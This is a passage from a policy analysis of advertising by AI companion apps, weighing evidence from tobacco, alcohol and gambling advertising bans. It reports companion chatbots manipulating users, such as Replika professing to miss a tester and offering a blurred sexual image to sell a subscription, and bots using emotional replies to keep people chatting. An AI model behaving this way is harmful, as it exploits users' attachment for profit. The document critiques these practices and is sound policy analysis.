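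Unlike a poster, a re-engagement message can be aimed at someone who is trying to cut down and can mention what they have said before. The best evidence that such messages might work is De Freitas and colleagues' finding that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting for longer. But those people still had the app open, whereas a notification has to bring someone back from whatever else they are doing, and may just annoy them. A company could measure the effect in a week by switching notifications off for a random tenth of its users.

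Other messages promote paid upgrades. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes a test of Replika by the legal scholar Claire Boine. She had set the app to friendship mode, but within three minutes, and after only sixteen messages, the chatbot wrote that it missed her and asked to send her a selfie. The app then showed her a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to unblur it. The groups that complained to the FTC describe the same tactic and add that Replika's chatbots suggested upgrading at especially emotional or sexual moments. Brigham and colleagues found subscription advertisements on EVA AI Girlfriend written as if the companion were speaking.

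A rule that covered only advertising aimed at new users and in-chat advertising for other companies' products would miss these sales pitches. But they may be the kind of marketing most likely to exploit users' attachment, because the character the user cares about appears to be the one asking for money.

Figueroa's main concern is advertising for other products inside these conversations. The argument starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that each social setting has its own norms about who may use information and for what purpose. People expect a hotel's booking chatbot to monitor what they type and try to sell them a room, but they expect sympathy from a companion and tell it things they would not tell a salesperson. A companion that uses this information to recommend a product breaks the norms people relied on when they shared it. Figueroa accepts that the loss to any one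 user may be trivial, but thinks that at scale the practice would change what people can expect from such conversations. Figueroa proposes firmly separating commercial from personal exchanges and banning undisclosed promotion in personal ones.

This is a strong argument against hidden advertising, because users can't discount a recommendation if they don't know it is paid for. The case against labelled advertising is weaker. Human friends recommend products too, and someone who can't afford a subscription might prefer a companion with clearly labelled advertisements to no companion. If people got used to advertisements in these chats, an argument based on their expectations would also be weaker, although Figueroa would see that change in expectations as the harm.

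Even a labelled advertisement can draw on what the user confided. Someone who tells a companion that she feels ugly may see an advertisement for cosmetic surgery, and the label "sponsored" won't make the timing less cruel. A rule could let companies sell advertising space around a chat but forbid them to choose advertisements based on its contents. HiWaifu could still show its full-screen videos under that rule, so companies would keep some of the income.

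It's unclear how much companies now use the contents of chats for advertising. Brigham and colleagues found that Character.AI declared using six types of data to track people across other companies' apps and websites, more than any other app they checked on Apple's App Store. Those declarations cover broad categories such as device identifiers, so they don't show that Character.AI passes on what people write.

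### How well platforms enforce their own rules

Most of the explicit advertisements described above already broke the rules of the platform that carried them. The ad network Moloco told the ASA that Dialogue's advertisements broke its policies, and Google told the ASA the same about Aurai's. Both companies removed the advertisements, but only after people had complained.

The best figures on enforcement come from a related product, "nudifiers", which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. Meta announced in June 2025 that it was building technology to detect advertisements for them. Later that year, Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found 4,215 such advertisements that had run since the announcement. By the time Meta blocked one site's advertisements, the operator had placed 330 more through other pages and accounts. In 2026, Indicator counted at least 11,336 advertisements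 for nudifiers since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of these, but they had reached millions of users.

An advertisement can have its effect within a few days, so even a removal rate of six in seven matters less than how many people see the advertisements first. Meta also earns money from advertisements until it removes them. A legal limit on companion advertising would probably work badly if it relied on platforms to remove material after complaints. It would work better if platforms had to verify advertisers in advance and faced fines for carrying prohibited advertisements.

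Enforcing restrictions only against advertisers would often fail. The companies behind SoulTalk and Aurai never answered the ASA, which could only refer them to its sister body's compliance team. Established companies such as Replika have more to lose and would be more likely to comply. An advertising ban could therefore leave companion advertising to sellers who ignore the ban, at least until platforms learned to stop them.

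Platforms would also need to know which advertisements are for companions. In the ASA's monitoring study, one sexual romance game got past a publisher's filters because the ad networks had classed it as a brain and puzzle game. Another appeared under "role play", a category the publisher then blocked entirely, even though it includes innocent games. A separate category for AI companions would be an inexpensive first step. It would also make a broad rule easier to apply than the present ones, because a reviewer can judge more reliably whether an advertisement leads to a companion app than whether a pose is too suggestive.

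### Does the advertising bring in users?

None of the studies and reports described here measures what share of a companion app's users arrive through paid advertising, or tests whether seeing the ads makes people more likely to start using the app. The only evidence is indirect and conflicting.

The nudifier Crush AI had about 240,000 visitors across three of its web addresses, and 90% of that traffic came from Facebook or Instagram, according to 404 Media. Companion apps probably depend less on advertising, because people can find them in app stores and are more willing to recommend them to friends. But Indicator reports that Linky advertises aggressively on Meta, has more than 10 million downloads on Google's app store and took in $700,000 from in-app purchases in a month. Skywork, Linky's developer, presumably believes the advertising pays for itself.

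Many people need no advertisement to find a chatbot, because one is already in an app they use. Snapchat, for example, put its My AI chatbot in users' contact lists. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, most of the British adults who had turned to AI for company or support had used a general assistant. That use would probably continue even if all advertising for companion apps stopped.

Even a company's own records can overstate the effect of its advertising. Suppose 10,000 people see an advertisement and 100 of them install the app. The company will credit the advertisement with 100 new users. But if 60 people in a similar group of 10,000 install the app without seeing the advertisement, it caused only 40 of the installations. If 25 of those 40 people switched from another companion app, the advertisement brought only 15 new people to companion apps. A government deciding whether to restrict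 the advertising should care mainly about those 15, even though all 40 matter to the company.

A platform such as Meta could measure how much advertising increases companion use by randomly withholding all companion advertisements from some adults for three months. If 1% of that group started using a companion, the study would need about 160,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rate of 1.1% in the other group. That is feasible, since the nudifier advertisements that Indicator and the American Sunlight Project investigated reached about 360,000 people in the EU and UK alone. Researchers should count the use of every companion app, not only the advertised ones, and survey some of the new users six months later about their sleep, their friendships and whether they wish they used the app less. Advertising might attract lonelier people than word of mouth does, in which case it could increase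 harm by a larger percentage than it increases the number of users.

A cheaper test may already be possible, because Skywork paused Linky's advertising in the UK but presumably continued it elsewhere. A data firm could compare downloads of Linky and its rivals in the UK with those in Ireland and Australia before and after the pause. If Linky's UK downloads fell while its rivals' rose by as much, the advertising had mainly been moving users between apps. If total UK downloads fell, that would be the first real support for premise 4.

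## What tobacco advertising bans achieved

Premise 5 is that marketing restrictions would reduce uptake or harm at an acceptable cost. Governments have restricted advertising more strictly for tobacco than for alcohol or gambling, so any effect should be easiest to find there. Comprehensive bans have probably reduced smoking by a few per cent in rich countries and perhaps by more in poorer ones. Banning advertising in only one or two media seems to have had little effect. Economists still disagree about whether comprehensive bans worked.

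### From one channel to nearly all

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971. Sales rose at first, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. This may be because most anti-smoking advertisements disappeared too. Broadcasters had been running them under the Fairness Doctrine, which required them to air both sides of a controversy, and no longer had to once the cigarette commercials stopped. An old magazine article on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that cigarette consumption per person fell by 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1970, while the anti-smoking advertisements were running, and by 1.6% a year over the whole period from 1964 to 1970. The timing suggests that the advertisements reduced smoking but doesn't prove it, because news about smoking and cancer was spreading in the same years.

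Lawsuits led to the next large American step. In 1997 R.J. Reynolds dropped Joe Camel, a cartoon mascot that critics accused of attracting children. The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, between the largest cigarette companies and 46 states, then banned cartoons, billboards and branded clothing, but still allowed price promotions and advertising in magazines and shops. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, predicted that the billboard ban would do little to change advertising spending or smoking. They thought the $1.5 billion that the companies would pay for public education could do more, reducing tobacco use by about 2%. In the five years after the settlement, the companies' spending on advertising and promotion more than doubled, mostly through discounts.

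The European Union's directive of 2003 banned tobacco advertising in print, on radio and online, as well as tobacco sponsorship of cross-border events, but left posters and cinemas to national governments. Germany allowed cigarette billboards until 2022. Article 13 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, also from 2003, commits each country that joins to a comprehensive ban within five years, as far as its constitution allows. Most have not complied. Of the 182 parties, 17 have banned every type of promotion on the treaty's list and 37 have banned none, according to the medical publisher BMJ Group.

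### Why partial bans may fail

Saffer (2003) explains in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* that banning advertising in only some channels is a problem because each extra dollar of advertising brings in fewer customers than the last, and a company that loses one channel can spend more in the others.

Suppose a company divides a $100 million advertising budget equally among television, radio, magazines and billboards, and wins 50,000 new customers through each. Suppose also that quadrupling the money spent in a channel only doubles the customers it brings. The table shows what happens as a government bans advertising in the channels one by one.

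| Channels still open | Spending in each | New customers if the company moves the money | New customers if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $25m | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | $33m | 173,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 | $50m | 141,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | $100m | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If the company moves its money, it loses 27,000 customers from the first closure and 100,000 from the last. It could win back the first 27,000 by raising its budget to $133 million.

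After the 1971 advertising ban, cigarette companies moved money into print, according to *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999). Their total advertising spending dropped sharply but passed its old level within five years, according to Qi's *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2011). The published version of Qi's paper attributes 26% of the increase to learning and the rest to industry dynamics.

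Leaving even one channel open to tobacco advertising can matter. *Bridging the Divide in India’s Tobacco Epidemic* describes a Mumbai survey in which tobacco users said advertising outside shops had almost vanished. But shops in India still display oversized boards, stickers and posters, sometimes without selling any tobacco.

The example probably makes a partial ban look more effective than it would be for cigarettes, because it counts every customer as new to the product, when many would be smokers switching brands. Saffer notes that tobacco and alcohol companies spent 6% to 9% of their sales revenue on advertising, compared with about 3% for the average American firm, because they competed more through advertising than through price. At that level, the last few million dollars of advertising may produce almost no additional smokers.

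### Estimates from many countries

The main studies compare changes in smoking between countries that banned advertising and countries that did not. Saffer and Chaloupka used data from 22 rich countries. They called a ban limited if it covered three or four of seven channels (television, radio, print, outdoor advertising, cinema, shops and sponsorship) and comprehensive if it covered five or more. They allowed for prices, incomes and unemployment, for lasting differences between countries, and for changes that affected every country in the same year.

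*The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries* (Blecher, 2008) applied the same method to 51 countries, 30 of them developing.

| Study | Countries and years | Limited ban | Comprehensive ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffer and Chaloupka | 22 rich countries, 1970–1992 | Little or no effect | −6.3% |
| Blecher, all countries | 51 countries, 1990–2003 | −2.6%, not significant | −6.7% |
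| Blecher, developing countries | 29 countries, 1990–2003 | −13.6% | −23.5% |
| Nelson | 20 rich countries, 1970–1995 | No effect | No effect |

Blecher reports that Saffer and Chaloupka found no clear effect of advertising bans when they used all their data, and found one for comprehensive bans only when they looked at the years from 1984. Their explanation, that few countries changed their rules before then, is reasonable, but a result that depends on the choice of years deserves less trust.

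Blecher's figure of 6.7% is of borderline statistical significance. The figures for developing countries are slightly too high because Blecher read them directly off a logarithmic scale; the exact reductions are about 13% and 21%. The estimate for limited bans in these countries also comes from very few cases, because only one of the 30 countries had such a ban in 1990 and none did by 2005.

When Blecher allowed for addiction by including each country's consumption in the previous year, the effect of bans largely disappeared. There was only weak evidence of a small effect from comprehensive bans in developing countries. But the effects of price and income also disappeared. Higher prices do reduce smoking, so this version of the test was probably too weak to detect real effects.

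Nelson made the sharpest criticism in *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans* (2003). In rich countries, smoking fell over the same decades in which governments added bans, and two things that both follow a trend will look related even if neither affects the other. Nelson therefore studied yearly changes in consumption instead of its level, and found no effect from bans of any strength. He argued that the decline in smoking led to the bans, because politicians could restrict cigarette advertising with little political risk once smokers had become a smaller group.

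Blecher objects that Nelson did not allow for changes affecting every country in the same year, such as shifts in attitudes to smoking. But *The Effect of Cigarette Advertising Bans on Consumption* (2008), which combined the published studies, found no significant effect, like Nelson.

### Starting and quitting

Total consumption may be the wrong measure, at least over a few years. Saad, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence*, combined 16 studies and looked separately at whether people smoked, started or quit. In places with bans, people were 37% less likely to start (95% confidence interval 18% to 52%), but smokers were not measurably more likely to quit. The odds of being a smoker were 20% lower, which is a smaller reduction than 20% fewer smokers. If 25% of adults would otherwise smoke, about 21% do with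 a ban.

If advertising mainly recruits new smokers, bans should affect starting more than quitting, and total consumption should fall slowly. Suppose the average smoker smokes for 40 years, so that one smoker in 40 is new each year. Cutting new smokers by 37% would then reduce the total by less than 1% a year. A study of yearly changes, such as Nelson's, could easily miss that, although it would mean many fewer smokers after 20 years. Saad and colleagues did find a larger difference in smoking in studies covering five to ten years than in those covering shorter periods.

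The advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) cites a review of 19 studies that followed more than 29,000 people aged 8 to 18. The review concluded that tobacco marketing makes adolescents more likely to start smoking. Such studies can overstate the effect of marketing, because teenagers who are already curious about smoking may notice more cigarette advertisements.

The 2025 results have serious weaknesses too. The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to any particular country. Only four studies measured whether people started smoking. BMJ Group notes that most of the 16 were observational, and that 81% had a moderate risk of bias and the other 19% a high risk. Most also assessed partial bans, which Saffer and Chaloupka found do little. Partial bans may work better than the older research suggested, at least on young people,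 or the places that introduced them may have been reducing smoking in other ways.

### Separating the ban from everything else

Governments that ban tobacco advertising usually introduce other tobacco controls at about the same time. Suppose a country bans advertising in the same year that a tax raises cigarette prices by 10%, and consumption falls by 6%. Blecher cites a consensus that a 10% price rise reduces consumption by about 4% in rich countries and by 4% to 8% in developing ones. In a rich country, the tax would therefore explain about 4 percentage points of the fall, leaving about 2 for the advertising ban and any new warnings or smoke-free laws combined. In a developing country, the tax could explain the whole fall.

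Researchers can adjust for price, as Blecher did, but adjusting for several laws introduced together is harder. Spain passed a partial anti-smoking law in 2005 and a comprehensive one in 2010, according to *The long-term impact of Spain's 2010 Anti-Smoking Law*, and both covered more than advertising. In the United States, teenage smoking fell steeply after the 1998 settlement, but tobacco companies also raised prices by 45 cents a pack that November, and some of the settlement money paid for anti-smoking campaigns aimed at young people.

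Comparing countries at a single point in time doesn't solve this. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* found less smoking in countries with stronger advertising bans, but also in countries that gave smokers more help to quit, and a government that does one will often do the other.

We know more about other tobacco policies than about advertising bans. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covered 476 studies of tobacco policy. Smoke-free laws reduced the odds of smoking by 19%, anti-smoking campaigns by 15% and tax rises by 12%. Its list of commonly studied policies includes bans on displaying tobacco in shops, but not broader advertising bans. Henriksen's review in *Tobacco Control* also notes that little is known about what marketing bans add to taxes, campaigns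 and smoke-free laws.

Blecher still supports bans, arguing that, alongside the other measures, they help make smoking less socially acceptable. That may be true, but it would be very hard to test, and a government that introduced only an advertising ban could not count on that effect.

### Who gains from a ban

An advertising ban can protect established companies, whose brands people already know, from new ones that need advertising to become known. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the American broadcast ban reduced competition between cigarette companies, and *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck more closely to their usual brand afterwards. Quebec's ban on advertising to children had a similar effect on breakfast cereals, with older ones gaining at the expense of newer ones, according to *Advertising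 Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry*.

Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, looked for this effect in 64 countries between 2001 and 2017. Mirza measured concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares, so ten equal companies would score 0.1 and a monopoly 1. The average was 0.44, and introducing a ban raised it by 0.06. The increase came from developing countries, with no effect in developed ones. The study found no statistically significant fall in smoking. Its year-by-year estimates suggest that concentration was lower eight to ten years before a ban than just before it, so some of the increase may have begun before the ban.

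With cigarettes, this side effect might do some good, because companies facing less competition can charge more, and higher prices reduce smoking. It would be more worrying with AI companions. A comprehensive ban could favour the most popular apps, which already have the most conversation logs to train on, and make it harder for a gentler product such as Flourish to find users. Meta would lose very little, since it can show its characters to people who already use Instagram.

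### What carries over to companions

Companion app companies would probably move advertising money between channels even faster than cigarette companies did. An advertiser can shift an online budget from Facebook to TikTok or paid influencers within a day, so a rule covering only one platform would achieve little. A comprehensive ban might be easier to enforce in some respects, though, because most companion apps reach phones through two app stores, run by Apple and Google, while tobacco companies can advertise in hundreds of thousands of small shops. Products that people use through a website, like Candy AI, would be harder to control.

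The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI companions. Cigarette companies advertised heavily to people who already knew what a cigarette was. The companion market is young and growing fast, and many people have never considered using such an app. Advertising may therefore recruit a larger share of companion users, in which case a ban would prevent more use than it did with tobacco, but would also keep more people from learning about something they might value. These are guesses, because nobody has measured how many users the advertising brings in.

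Cigarettes are also easier to define than AI companions. A company that could no longer advertise a companion might sell the same characters as a storytelling app or a life-simulation game. Some people would turn to ChatGPT or another general assistant, which its maker could still advertise for work and homework. A ban could therefore reduce the use of companion apps without much reducing the time people spend confiding in chatbots.

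The benefit of preventing use is also less certain for companions than for tobacco. Smoking is so deadly that reducing it by even 2% saves many lives, so governments can accept a lot of uncertainty about whether a policy works. If an advertising ban kept 6% of adult users away from companions, we wouldn't know whether those people were better or worse off on average. The case for a ban is stronger for minors, because the possible harm is severe and the tobacco evidence, though weak, suggests that bans are most effective at stopping people from starting.

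Finally, unlike a cigarette, a companion can advertise to its users in conversation. It can recommend a subscription, announce a new character or ask the user to invite a friend, even after the company has stopped buying advertisements. In the budget example, this would be a fifth channel that costs almost nothing and reaches only existing users and their friends. Closing it would require a rule about what the chatbot may write.

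Free samples raise a similar problem. Comprehensive tobacco bans usually forbid them because companies use them to recruit smokers. Most companion apps are free to start and few users subscribe, so nearly everyone is using something very like a free sample. A government that copied the tobacco rule word for word would abolish the apps' free versions, which is a far bigger step than taking their advertisements off Facebook.

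## What alcohol and gambling advertising rules achieved

Companies still advertise alcohol and gambling in most countries, so these products offer more evidence than tobacco on the partial rules that lawmakers are most likely to consider for AI companions. Norway probably reduced drinking a little by banning alcohol advertising in nearly every channel, and Lithuania may have reduced drunkenness among teenagers the same way. There is much less evidence that voluntary codes or audience thresholds have any effect. Some of the best evidence on gambling concerns messages companies send to people who already bet.

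### Young people who see more alcohol advertising drink more

Researchers have often asked teenagers how much alcohol marketing they see and then checked months or years later whether they drink. In 2017, Jernigan and colleagues reviewed 12 such studies, covering about 35,000 participants. Every study found that young people who saw more marketing later drank more. The link was clearest for binge drinking and other hazardous drinking, where the odds were 1.4 to 2.2 times as high among those who had seen more marketing.

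Scott, Muirhead and colleagues (2016) found less consistent results in *Does Industry-Driven Alcohol Marketing Influence Adolescent Drinking Behaviour*. They reviewed 35 studies of people aged 9 to 17, counting price and availability as marketing along with advertising. In 23 of the studies, at least some results showed no link between marketing and drinking, or a negative one.

Research since then has concentrated on online marketing. *Association between exposure to digital alcohol marketing and alcohol use* (Donaldson, Russell and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies with 62,703 participants, most of them adolescents. The odds of having drunk in the past month were 1.75 times as high among people who had seen such marketing as among those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.20). At that ratio, if 20% of unexposed teenagers had drunk in the past month, about 30% of exposed teenagers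 would have.

But 26 of the 31 studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether drinking or seeing alcohol content came first. Reverse causation is a bigger problem online than it was with billboards because, as Donaldson and colleagues point out, social media platforms show more alcohol content to people whose behaviour suggests they are interested in it. A survey asking AI companion users about the advertisements they had seen would have the same problem.

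Alcohol advertising can enlarge the market, although drinks companies have long argued that it only moves drinkers between brands. In 2003 an industry-backed policy group told a World Health Organization meeting that the evidence did not support the idea that awareness of advertising makes young people drink more, according to *The effect of alcohol advertising, marketing and portrayal on drinking behaviour*. But Public Health Scotland's *Rapid review of evidence about alcohol marketing and advertising* (2025) describes an analysis of 40 of the advertising trade's own publications, which found campaigns that had increased drinking by recruiting new drinkers, inventing new occasions for drinking and targeting heavy drinkers. These campaigns probably worked better than most, because agencies like to publicise their successes.

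### What happened after alcohol bans

Evidence that advertising increases drinking doesn't establish that a ban would reduce it. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, found only four usable studies on bans and restrictions by May 2014. *Does banning or restricting advertising for alcohol result in less drinking*, its summary, recommends neither for nor against a ban. In one study, 80 young Dutch men watched a film with commercial breaks, and those who saw neutral commercials had 0.73 fewer drinks over an hour and a half than those who saw alcohol commercials. Two other studies covered bans in Canadian provinces, after which beer consumption rose by 1.1%. The confidence interval ran from a 5% fall to a 7% rise, so the bans may have modestly reduced consumption, modestly increased it or had no effect.

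From July 1975, Norway banned advertising in all media for drinks above 2.5% alcohol. *The alcohol advertising ban in Norway* (Rossow, 2021) analysed recorded sales from 1960 to 2006 and estimated that the ban caused an immediate and lasting reduction of about 7%. The standard error implies a range of roughly 3% to 11%. The reduction is not obvious in a graph of sales and appears only after adjusting for prices and wages.

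Because Rossow analysed year-to-year changes, the estimate depends mainly on sales in 1975 and 1976, and anything else unusual in those years would also affect it. The data also exclude home production and other unrecorded alcohol, which made up about a fifth of Norwegian drinking. On the other hand, Norwegian radio and television carried no commercials in 1975, so the ban removed less advertising than a similar ban would today.

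Expert reviewers have reached opposite conclusions from this small body of research. *Restricting alcohol marketing to reduce alcohol consumption* (Manthey, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2024) found 11 studies of rule changes and judged the evidence insufficient. Six of the studies showed no effect and two showed an increase in drinking. A working group at the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence that strong bans reduce drinking "sufficient" (Gapstur, Mariosa and colleagues, 2025, *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*). Jürgen Rehm was an author of both papers.

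Gapstur and colleagues relied on four studies, one of them Rossow's. They called a ban strong if it prohibited advertising for all types of alcohol in at least one major medium, which would include many partial bans. They also report that a study of 17 rich countries between 1975 and 2000 found 3.8% less drinking under broadcast bans. Rossow cites what appears to be the same study, by Nelson, as finding no effect. The effect is unlikely to be large if it depends this much on which of the study's results is cited.

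### Teenage drunkenness in Lithuania

In January 2018 Lithuania banned nearly all alcohol marketing, including on social media. *Full alcohol marketing ban and adolescent drinking patterns* (Correia, Manthey and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 15- and 16-year-olds there with surveys in Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia and Poland, using 84,189 responses from four years between 2007 and 2019. Lithuanian teenagers reported being drunk an average of 2.31 times a year in 2007, the most of the six countries, and 0.73 times in 2019, the fewest. After adjusting for other policies and for the general decline in teenage drinking, Correia and colleagues estimated that the ban had cut the frequency of drunkenness by 35%.

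The ban's effect is hard to isolate because Lithuania changed other alcohol policies around the same time. On the day the ban began, the country also shortened shop hours for alcohol and raised the minimum purchase age from 18 to 20. It had already more than doubled the tax on beer and wine, according to *The Comprehensive Alcohol Advertising Ban in Lithuania*. Correia and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these measures by scoring each country's policies in each survey year, but six countries and four surveys give only 24 combinations to compare, however many teenagers answered.

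One result suggests that Correia and colleagues did not fully separate the effect of the advertising ban from the effects of other policies. In their main model, moving from the loosest to the strictest rules on who may buy alcohol increases drunkenness by 64%, which is hard to believe. Because Lithuania tightened those rules on the same day as it banned advertising, the ban's estimated benefit has to be larger to offset this supposed harm. When they left the purchase rules out, the estimated effect of the ban fell to 21%. That may be closer to the truth, though it could still include some of the effect of the higher purchase age.

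The abstract also says that drunkenness would have been nearly twice as frequent without the ban. But the figures in the results section are 1.31 occasions a year without the ban and 0.94 with it, which is about 40% more without the ban.

A separate study of Poland and the Baltic countries, described by Public Health Scotland, found no significant link between marketing restrictions and total drinking from 2000 to 2020, although taxes and limits on availability did reduce it. Both studies could be right if advertising affects teenagers more than it affects the adults who drink most of the alcohol.

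### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Studies of exposure probably overstate the effect of advertising, for the reasons given above, but studies of bans can easily understate it. Suppose that under-18s drink 4% of a country's alcohol and that a ban reduces their drinking by a quarter. Total sales would fall by 1%, which is too little to detect in a study as imprecise as the Canadian ones.

*Normative value of 'best buys' and the case of bans* (Casswell, Babor and colleagues, 2024) makes several other objections to judging bans by total sales. Most of the bans in the research were partial, and companies could advertise elsewhere. Brands keep the goodwill from past advertising for years. In countries where most adults already drink, marketing adds few drinkers in the short run, but it helps recruit the next generation.

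These points are reasonable, but they make the case for bans harder to test. If a ban can leave sales unchanged for years and still count as a success, no study of sales can show that it failed. Some supporters cite models, such as one estimating that a marketing ban in New Zealand would save 226,000 years of healthy life. Such models have to assume how much a ban reduces drinking, so they can't be evidence that it does.

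The best test of an advertising ban is to follow young people for several years in places with and without one. The comparison is essential because drinking can fall without a ban. In the United States, the share of final-year high-school students who had drunk in the past month fell from 72% in 1980 to 43.5% in 2009, according to data in *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking*, although alcohol advertising stayed legal throughout. A ban introduced in 1980 would have appeared to work even if it had no effect.

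Casswell and colleagues also argue that advertising is likely to increase consumption most in expanding markets, where many people have yet to try the product. That fits the suggestion that an advertising ban would prevent more use of AI companions than of an established product.

### What France lets advertisers show

The French alcohol law of 1991, the Loi Évin, lists what advertisers may do and forbids everything else. It bans alcohol advertising on television and in cinemas, and alcohol sponsorship of sport. Permitted advertisements must give only factual information about the drink and carry a health warning. A list of permitted content is less open to dispute than a ban on "glamorous" advertising would be, and it covers new advertising techniques without an amendment.

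The effect of the content rules on drinking is unknown. Public Health Scotland describes an experiment with 696 French participants, who were more inclined to buy and drink alcohol after seeing advertisements that broke the rules than after seeing plain ones that followed them. The difference disappeared among people over 22. In another experiment, images of parties and sport made advertisements more appealing to young adults, and adding people to the images usually increased the appeal further. Both experiments measured what people said straight after seeing an advertisement, not how much they drank.

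The compulsory warning seems to be the weakest part of the law. In interviews with 26 young people, about two-thirds remembered it and some could recite it, but most said it did not affect what they bought. Specific warnings may work better. In a British experiment with 2,421 adults, three separate health warnings reduced a drink's appeal more than "Please drink responsibly" did.

Brands have also got round the sponsorship ban by using a slogan, colour or shape in place of a name, a practice researchers call alibi marketing. One beer brand appeared this way 144 times in two matches at the Euro 2016 football tournament in France. Heineken sponsored a rugby competition called the "H Cup" in France, and it advertised beside football pitches with its red star and the words "Enjoy Responsibly", according to *Alcohol Marketing during the UEFA EURO 2016 Football Tournament*.

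### Ireland's limits on some channels

Ireland has restricted alcohol advertising in stages. In November 2019 it banned alcohol advertising on public transport and restricted it in cinemas and some outdoor places. Critchlow and Moodie (2021), in *Awareness of alcohol marketing one year after initial implementation*, surveyed about 1,000 adults just before the change and another 1,000 a year later. In both surveys, most people remembered seeing alcohol marketing in the past month. Awareness fell where advertising had been restricted, but the second survey took place during the pandemic, when people were using buses and cinemas less anyway.

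A later study addressed that problem by comparing the Republic with Northern Ireland, which had no such restrictions. After two years, awareness of advertising on public transport and in cinemas had fallen further in the Republic, though awareness of outdoor advertising had not. The researchers also asked about ten channels that the law did not restrict. Awareness fell for print, radio, competitions and sponsorship, and stayed about the same for social media. This is some evidence against companies simply moving their advertising elsewhere, but the study measured what people remembered, not advertising spending or alcohol consumption.

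Ireland also banned alcohol advertising on the playing area during sports events from November 2021, except for logos on clothing (*Alcohol branding during rugby union matches in Ireland*). Some branding stayed because the law did not clearly cover alibi marketing or alcohol-free beers that share a name with an ordinary beer. Alcohol-free beers can advertise the parent brand to children. *Adolescents' Exposure to Zero‐Alcohol Advertisements and Attitudes and Consumption Intentions Towards Alcohol* found that every zero-alcohol advertisement tested appealed to at least some minors, although none contained anything aimed at them.

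### Audience thresholds

Britain bars alcohol and gambling advertisements from media where more than 25% of the audience are minors. The rule limits the proportion of minors in an audience but not their number, so an advertisement with a large audience can still reach many minors.

Suppose a rule bans alcohol advertising on videos where more than 25% of viewers are under 18. A beer company may still advertise on a video with 8 million viewers, 22% of them minors, and its advertisement reaches 1.76 million minors. The rule keeps the advertisement off a cartoon clip with 100,000 viewers, 60% of them minors, which protects 60,000. The advertiser loses almost nothing, and the permitted video reaches 29 times as many minors as the cartoon clip.

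Only about a fifth of the British population is under 18, so anything that all age groups watch equally falls within the British limit. The American drinks industry's limit has the same weakness, because it is close to the share of Americans under the drinking age. These limits keep advertisements off media that are unusually popular with young people but allow them nearly everywhere else.

*Too young to pour* reports that underage viewers of American cable television saw alcohol advertisements 28.5 billion times in 2017 and 2018, and that only 2.3% of those exposures broke the industry's placement guidelines. Perfect compliance would still have left the other 97.7%. Chinese children's channels carry no alcohol advertising, but *Estimated Exposure to Televised Alcohol Advertisements Among Children and Adolescents* concludes that minors are still likely to see it on general channels.

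Time-of-day limits have a related problem. Correia and colleagues report that when the Netherlands restricted alcohol commercials to late at night in 2010, young children saw fewer of them but high-risk adolescents saw more.

A lower threshold would help, but it would stop advertisers from reaching adults through more media. A regulator could also limit the number of minors reached, which would cover the video with 8 million viewers. Online platforms can do better still by showing an advertisement only to adults, if they know which users are adults. All these rules depend on accurate age data. If a fifth of the minors watching the video had told the platform they were adults, its measured share of minors would be 17.6% instead of the true 22%.

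### Industry codes and compliance

Drinks companies have often preferred to write their own advertising rules. A review of 19 studies of the content of alcohol advertisements, described by Public Health Scotland, found that breaches of these voluntary codes were common on television and in magazines. Companies were especially likely to break the rules meant to protect young people and those against linking alcohol with social or sexual success. Public Health Scotland concludes that self-regulation doesn't reduce exposure or protect vulnerable groups.

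The wording of a code can matter as much as how well companies obey it. Many codes forbid only advertisements that appeal *primarily* or *strongly* to minors, so an advertisement that appeals to everyone is allowed.

Statutory rules can fail in a similar way. A 2012 New Zealand law limited where supermarkets could display and advertise alcohol. Researchers had children wear cameras and found that the children encountered alcohol marketing on every supermarket visit, both before and after the change. Another team audited nine supermarkets and found that they mostly followed the law but made full use of its vague boundaries.

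Lithuania has done much better. Its regulator monitors social media, can block websites and fines offenders. Only 1.4% of the posts it monitored broke the ban. A near-total ban is also easier to check, because an inspector who sees a beer advertisement doesn't have to work out who else saw it.

### What gambling advertising does to people who bet

Gambling researchers have stronger evidence on how advertising affects individual behaviour. The 2022 men's football World Cup provided a natural experiment in Britain, where the matches were split between the BBC, which carries no advertising, and ITV, which does. University of Sheffield researchers followed several hundred English men aged 18 to 45 who bet on football, and found that the men bet 16% to 24% more often around matches on ITV than around those on the BBC. The broadcasters did not divide the matches at random, so some of the difference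 could reflect which games each one showed.

In a 2025 trial of direct marketing, researchers in Australia and Britain randomly assigned 227 regular Australian bettors either to opt out of betting companies' messages or to keep receiving them. Over two weeks, those who kept receiving them placed 23% more bets, spent 39% more money and reported 67% more short-term harm from betting. Participants knew which group they were in, and opting out may have reminded some to cut down. But unlike a survey, the trial rules out the possibility that the groups differed because heavy bettors attract more messages.

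This trial is also the closest existing evidence on re-engagement messages from AI companions, though the comparison is imperfect because a free bet, unlike a message saying "I miss you", is worth money.

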